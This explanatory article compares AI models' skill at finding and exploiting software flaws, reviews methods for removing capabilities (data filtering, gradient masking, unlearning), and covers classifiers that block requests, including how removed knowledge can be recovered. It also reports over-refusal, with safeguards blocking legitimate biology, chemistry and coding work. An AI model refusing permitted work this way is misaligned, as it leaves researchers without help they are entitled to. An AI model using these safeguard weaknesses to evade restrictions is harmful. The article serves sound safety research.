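Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test covers both skills. It gives a model about 830 targets from 228 up-to-date open-source projects, with no hints about where a flaw might be, and awards partial credit based on how serious a problem the model demonstrates. ExploitBench measures how close a model gets to a complete exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. The Firefox test consists of 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an old version of that browser into working exploits. CyScenarioBench uses simulated company networks to test whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage operation.

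The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed. In the first row, for example, it is $(79.4 - 38.5)/(80 - 38.5)$, or 99%.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox: attempts with any success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
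| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on every row. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, general improvements alone doubled the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which the model had any success and raised the number of complete ExploitBench exploits from 2 to 99. Transfer on this scale suggests that simply not working on a capability is a poor way to withhold it.

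The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found an even smaller difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It tried an early version of Opus 5 on three simulated networks and judged that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. On a version with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. On a simulated industrial control system, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview, the only model to have finished.

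The institute builds these networks with weaknesses that are common in real ones, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so success on them may depend less on difficult exploit development than success on Anthropic's Firefox test does. Nobody defends the networks, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on an organization that would notice and respond.

### Why exploit development lagged behind

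Opus 5 came much closer to Mythos 5 at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The most natural explanation is that ordinary programming gives a model practice at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. Programmers routinely look for bugs, which Anthropic calls a core part of developing secure software, but few ever write an exploit. Multi-step programming was also among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8. On this view, leaving out cyber training held back the model's ability to exploit flaws because other training doesn't exercise it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate.

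The two models' general scores support this explanation. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. If they are about equally capable overall, a large gap in exploit development needs a more specific cause, and cyber training is an obvious candidate. The similar scores also suggest that Anthropic could leave out cyber training without losing much general capability, though nobody knows how Opus 5 would have scored with it.

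But the general scores are too imprecise to settle the matter. The 95% interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3, and the one for Mythos 5 from 157.3 to 165.4, so either model could be several points ahead. Mythos 5 may also have strengths that the index misses. In biology, Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on automated tests, but Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger. If Mythos 5 is better than its test scores suggest in a field unrelated to cybersecurity, some of its lead in exploit development may not come from cyber training.

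A small difference in general ability could also produce a large gap in how often models complete exploits. If an exploit requires ten steps to all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will finish about 90% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish only about 60%. Finding a flaw may take fewer steps, in which case the two models would look almost equal at it.

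The near-tie at finding flaws might not be real either. If only about 80% of the OSS-Fuzz targets contain a flaw that any current model could find, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would get the same score even if Mythos 5 were much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer show differences among models at that level.

This is only a rough natural experiment for other reasons too. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in much more than their cyber training, and it is unclear how much of that training Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data only as a proprietary mix that includes public internet text, private datasets and text written by other models. The internet contains a lot about computer security, so Opus 5's training data probably covered the subject even though Anthropic did not train it on cyber tasks.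 A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same data, except that text about computer security would be removed for one copy.

Anthropic also relies on separate programs that block requests for exploits, rather than on weak cyber skills, to make the released Opus 5 safe. It turned its safeguards off when testing the model's cyber capabilities. The programs let people look for flaws in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but block the same search in compiled software, which is more useful to attackers. The developer can therefore restrict what users get from a capability the model still has.

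### Where Opus 5 did worse than earlier models

Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 in most areas, but the system card includes some declines from older models. On a forecasting test, in which a model predicts how a series of numbers will continue, Opus 5's error was 5.68, compared with 4.78 for Opus 4.7. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 on the other four research tasks for which Anthropic gives both models' scores, including writing faster code and training a simulated four-legged robot. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the forecasting result, so the decline could be due to chance, but a single index of capability would hide this kind of loss.

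There is better evidence that Opus 5 makes things up more often than Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that models have to answer from memory. The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of false answers was 6% higher. It abstained less often, at a rate closer to Mythos 5's.

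If those figures are percentage points, Opus 5 gave 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions, and abstained 17 fewer times. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so the change raises the score by five points. If a user considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good, the same change would lose seven points ($11 - 3 \times 6 = -7$).

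Whether Opus 5 improved on these questions depends on how much harm a false answer does. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, reasoning training similarly made models more accurate but less likely to answer "I don't know". Anthropic doesn't say what caused the change in Opus 5, but it found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure.

Opus 5 has, however, become more careful in at least one situation. In another of Anthropic's tests, a colleague gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and asks for something similar. A careful model reads the documentation before it runs anything. Opus 5 did this more reliably than any earlier Claude model and came close to a perfect score.

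## Experiments that remove one capability on purpose

Claude Opus 5 became good at finding software flaws without deliberate cyber training, so a developer who wants a model to lack a capability may have to do more than avoid training for it. The developer can filter the relevant text out of the training data, confine what the model learns from that text to a few weights and delete them later, or retrain a finished model to forget. The developer can also leave the capability in place and block requests for it. The first three methods change what the model can do, so they test whether removing one capability degrades others.

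### The forget set and the retain set

Researchers divide their test material into a forget set, covering what they want to remove, and a retain set, covering what they want to keep. They usually plot each model as a point, with its retain-set loss on the horizontal axis and its forget-set loss on the vertical axis. The best models are at the top left, where they predict the unwanted material badly and everything else well.

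A high forget loss alone is weak evidence that a method removed only the target capability, because a model that is bad at everything also has a high forget loss. Suppose two methods both raise the forget loss from 2.5 to 4.0, but one raises the retain loss from 2.5 to 2.6 and the other raises it to 3.2. The second method has mostly made the model worse in general. Researchers therefore compare forget losses between models with the same retain loss.

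The choice of retain set matters a lot. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that it should in principle include every fact outside the target, which is far more than anyone can test. They call the loss of unrelated knowledge over-forgetting. The opposite failure is under-forgetting, where the unwanted knowledge comes back when someone rewords the question.

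### Filtering the training data

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that were capable in biology but not in medicine. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous capabilities, which their models were too small to show. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics.

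Most filters discard whole documents, including text unrelated to the capability being removed. A news report about a war, for example, may contain one sentence about an outbreak of disease. About 77% of the documents in Rathi and Radford's web data contained at least one medical token. Their document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical.

They therefore also tried filtering individual tokens, in two ways. Masking kept the medical tokens in the model's input but did not train the model to predict them. Removal replaced them with a placeholder, so they never appeared in the input.

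Filtering individual tokens requires a label for each one. Rathi and Radford used an existing model, Gemma 2 9B, and a tool that splits its internal activity into thousands of separate features. About 600 of these responded to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label could then spread to adjacent tokens, so that it covered "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels and used it to do the filtering with little compute.

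In models with 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%. For the same damage to medicine, token filtering consistently damaged biology less than document filtering did.

They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the results as a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}.$$

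For the largest model, document filtering slowed learning of medical text by a factor of about 30, and token removal slowed it by a factor of more than 7,000. An ordinary model could therefore predict medical text as well as the token-removal model after less than 1/7,000 of the training. This doesn't mean the token-removal model was 7,000 times worse, or that teaching it medicine afterwards would take 7,000 times as much work.

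Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to the number of weights, so compute grew roughly with the square of a model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 22 million. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 seems to rely on extending the trend to smaller models.

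A large slowdown can also correspond to a fairly modest change in loss. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented but realistic exponent), cutting compute by a factor of 7,000 raises the loss by only 56%.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one attributed it to "bullying, peer pressure, and social media". With token filtering, models answered common health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as without it. But biology scores fell only slightly, and scores in the other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not noticeably change.

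After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-removal result is surprising because a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognizing medical questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only has to detect unfamiliar words. But all medicine is equally unfamiliar to such a model. Token-filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer couldn't easily train one to answer questions about the first and refuse questions about the second.

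Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, the slowdown was about a tenth as large. Even a few labelling errors made the effect much weaker. A developer can compensate for these errors by filtering more aggressively, but that removes more useful text and makes the model worse overall.

### Confining a subject to a few weights

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let a model learn an unwanted subject in a part of the network that they could later delete. They call the method selective gradient masking. In their main experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and treated biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, as the unwanted subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier in the text) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden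 units for biology.

| Training text | Weights the model uses to predict it | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first row keeps biology out of the rest of the network. The second trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved weights. In this experiment, the second row applied to a random 10% of the non-biology articles, and the other 90% was used as unlabelled text. After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero.

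Some biology always slips into the unlabelled text because the labels are imperfect, and a model trained with an ordinary filter learns from it. Gradient masking reduces this problem through an effect researchers call absorption. The reserved weights already help to predict biology, so a missed biology passage mostly changes those weights, and deleting them removes most of what the model learned from the passage.

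To measure how much unlabelled data leaks into the rest of the network, Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the unwanted subject, and they deliberately left a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network meant to hold Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, and the leak was smaller in larger models.

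The Wikipedia experiment compared gradient masking with two data filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the compute penalty, the share of its training that an ordinary model could skip and still match the masked or filtered model.

| Subject tested | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
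|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The penalties for general knowledge are negative because the training time saved by filtering went to more general text. The weak filter left every medicine and chemistry article in place, but the model still got worse at those subjects (the 7% penalty), presumably because learning biology helps with them. Some of the damage to related subjects therefore comes from losing this transfer, and better labels wouldn't prevent it.

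Whether gradient masking beats the weak filter depends on how much the last few percent of biology matter. A 95% penalty is a 20-fold slowdown and a 99% penalty is a 100-fold slowdown, so the difference is larger than it looks. But the larger penalty came with a much bigger loss in neighbouring subjects. Shilov and colleagues judge the methods by their whole trade-off curves, and at any given loss in neighbouring subjects, gradient masking removed the most biology.

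The method could also produce two models from one training run, with the complete version going to trusted users such as medical researchers. But the complete version learned biology poorly, with a penalty of 85%, because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. Looser masking helped a lot. These results all come from small models, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text.

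### Making a finished model forget

Filtering and gradient masking both mean training a new model. Unlearning changes a finished one. The simplest version, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. It moves each weight in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, \frac{\partial L_{\text{forget}}}{\partial w}.$$

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used it to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about those passages, about other passages on the same subject and about unrelated subjects.

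| Questions about | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages to forget | 61.4% | 52.1% | −9.3 |
| The same subject | 57.9% | 54.3% | −3.6 |
| Unrelated subjects | 59.0% | 56.2% | −2.9 |

The removal was incomplete and poorly targeted. The model could still answer most of the questions it had answered before, and its accuracy fell almost a third as much on unrelated subjects as on the target. The unrelated damage was worse when measured by loss, which rose by about 1.6 on the passages to forget and by 0.84, about half as much, on unrelated ones.

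As in the plant experiment, training a model on one thing affects others more if its internal patterns for them are similar, and the same is true of training in reverse to make it forget. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a result of this kind for simple statistical models. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds it in practice, where unlearning did the most damage to the retained examples closest to the forget set. Su and colleagues could predict much of the damage before unlearning anything. For gradient ascent on the Llama model, measures such as the similarity between two sets of passages accounted for about 82% of the variation in damage, including for subjects not used to fit the predictor.

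Better methods try to protect the retain set explicitly. One of the best known is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Rathi and Radford used for comparison. It minimizes

$$L = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the model's internal activity on a text $x$, measured at a middle layer, and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's activity on the same text. The first term scrambles the activity on forget texts $x_f$ by pushing it towards a fixed vector with random direction $u$ and strength $c$. The second keeps the activity on retain texts $x_r$ as it was, much as replay does for a model's outputs, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term. After RMU, Rathi and Radford's largest model had a medical loss about three times as high as after token removal. But scrambling knowledge doesn't necessarily erase it, and capabilities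 removed by unlearning have often proved recoverable, as have many that fine-tuning suppresses by accident.

Stronger unlearning also tends to be less selective. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), a Llama model started with scores of about 50 on both the forget set and the retain set. One method lowered the forget score by 6.3 points and the retain score by 1.5, but it left most of the target in place. Negative preference optimization, a more aggressive method, lowered the scores by 22.9 and 15.8. On a Qwen model, none of the three methods tested was both effective and selective. They lowered the forget score by 22 to 27 points and the retain score by 11 to 24.

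Knowledge editing is closely related to unlearning, but it replaces one fact with another, such as the name of a country's president. A single edit may do no visible harm, but keeping a model up to date takes thousands of edits, and the damage is likely to build up. Suppose, as before, that the loss on other tasks rises as $2d^2$, where $d$ is the distance the weights have moved, and that each edit moves them by 0.01. One edit then adds 0.0002 to the loss. If the edits all point in unrelated directions, the distance grows with the square root of their number, and 5,000 edits add 1.0. If they all point the same way, 100 edits add 2.0. Testing an editing method on one fact at a time would miss this. The same worry applies to repeated unlearning, so it is encouraging that Peleg and colleagues' method, JensUn++, gave the best balance of forgetting and retention among those they compared, whether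 they removed targets one after another or together.

### Blocking requests instead

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and put a classifier in front of the model, like the ones that block requests to Opus 5 for exploits. Such a classifier also blocks some legitimate requests because they look suspicious.

Averaged over all users, that loss can be tiny. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38% and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of real use and adds about 1% to the computing cost. It is cheaper because a simple check of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

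But most people never ask about anything near the boundary. If one harmless query in a hundred concerned biology and the classifier blocked 5% of those, the overall refusal rate would be 0.05%, but a biologist would still have one in 20 biology questions refused. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so some of the errors were due to the classifier's limited knowledge of chemistry.

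Claude Fable 5 is the most extreme case so far. CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* describes it as the same underlying model as Mythos, with a weaker model answering requests on sensitive topics. When it launched in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% on the GPQA Diamond science questions when the weaker model answered those it refused, and at 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score on Vals AI's index by only 0.2 points, so this loss, too, is almost invisible in the average.

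Much of this was deliberate. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Anthropic had also just introduced a stricter cyber classifier, which flagged more routine coding and debugging. At first, it blocked almost all biology requests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which still made the model unsuitable for professional biology research.

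Better classifiers will reduce these losses but can't eliminate them, because some harmful and beneficial requests are identical. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. No program can tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker if they type the same words, so the developer has to find out who is asking. Anthropic does this for computer security, where verified defenders can apply to have some blocks removed.

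A model can refuse many requests without being good at picking out the dangerous ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design requests, in matched sets that differed mainly in how dangerous the target protein was. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The study measured precision with Youden's $J$, which is roughly the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching risky requests. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a fixed safety policy rather than the model's judgement of each case.

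### The four methods compared

| Method | Precision | Main cost | Durability | Neighbouring skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data | High for tokens, lower for documents | Labelling the data and training a new model | High, but users can supply the missing information | Small loss with token filtering, large with a strict document filter |
| Gradient masking | High, even with labelling errors | A new model, with about 5% less efficient training | About as high as filtering | Moderate loss |
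| Unlearning | Often low | A short period of extra training | Often low | Often a large loss |
| Blocking requests | Varies widely between models | Refused requests and about 1% more computing | Lasts while the developer controls access | No loss in the model, but some users can't reach them |

The table combines experiments on very different models, so it is only a rough guide. The order of durability is fairly well supported, since Rathi and Radford, and Shilov and colleagues, each compared their method with RMU on the same models and found RMU's effects much easier to reverse. There is less evidence about neighbouring skills, and none of these experiments tested all four methods on one model with the same set of neighbouring skills.

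The best choice also depends on how the developer releases the model. A classifier is useless once people can download the weights and run the model without it. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can correct a mistake in the classifier in weeks, as Anthropic did with biology, and can give different users different access. But a developer who filtered virology out of the training data would have to train the model further to restore that knowledge.

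### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), in tests unlearning can remove the biographies of invented authors without much damage, but in subjects with both harmful and beneficial uses it also weakens harmless related skills.

Whether a fact can be removed without damaging other abilities depends on whether the model can work it out from what remains. A model can't infer an invented author's birthplace from anything else it knows, and nothing else depends on that fact, so it can be removed cleanly. But deleting every text that contains 17 × 24 = 408 won't make a model forget the answer if it can multiply, because it can calculate it again. The developer would have to damage the model's ability to multiply, which would make it get thousands of other products wrong too.

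Most skills are somewhere in between. Medicine contains many facts that no one could deduce, such as which bacterium causes botulism, which may be why Rathi and Radford could remove so much medical knowledge with so little loss in biology. Writing an exploit depends more on understanding how programs work, which a model also needs for ordinary programming. Filtering out every article on computer security would remove the names of known flaws and the standard tricks, but a strong programmer could rediscover some of them.

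Rathi and Radford make a similar distinction about their own method. Their classifier looks for text about medicine, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. The two usually overlap, but a filter for one can miss the other. A filtered model also keeps its general ability to read and reason, so it may be able to use a medical text in its prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to have the same weakness.

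Filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, but Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a dangerous capability from the few examples the filter misses.
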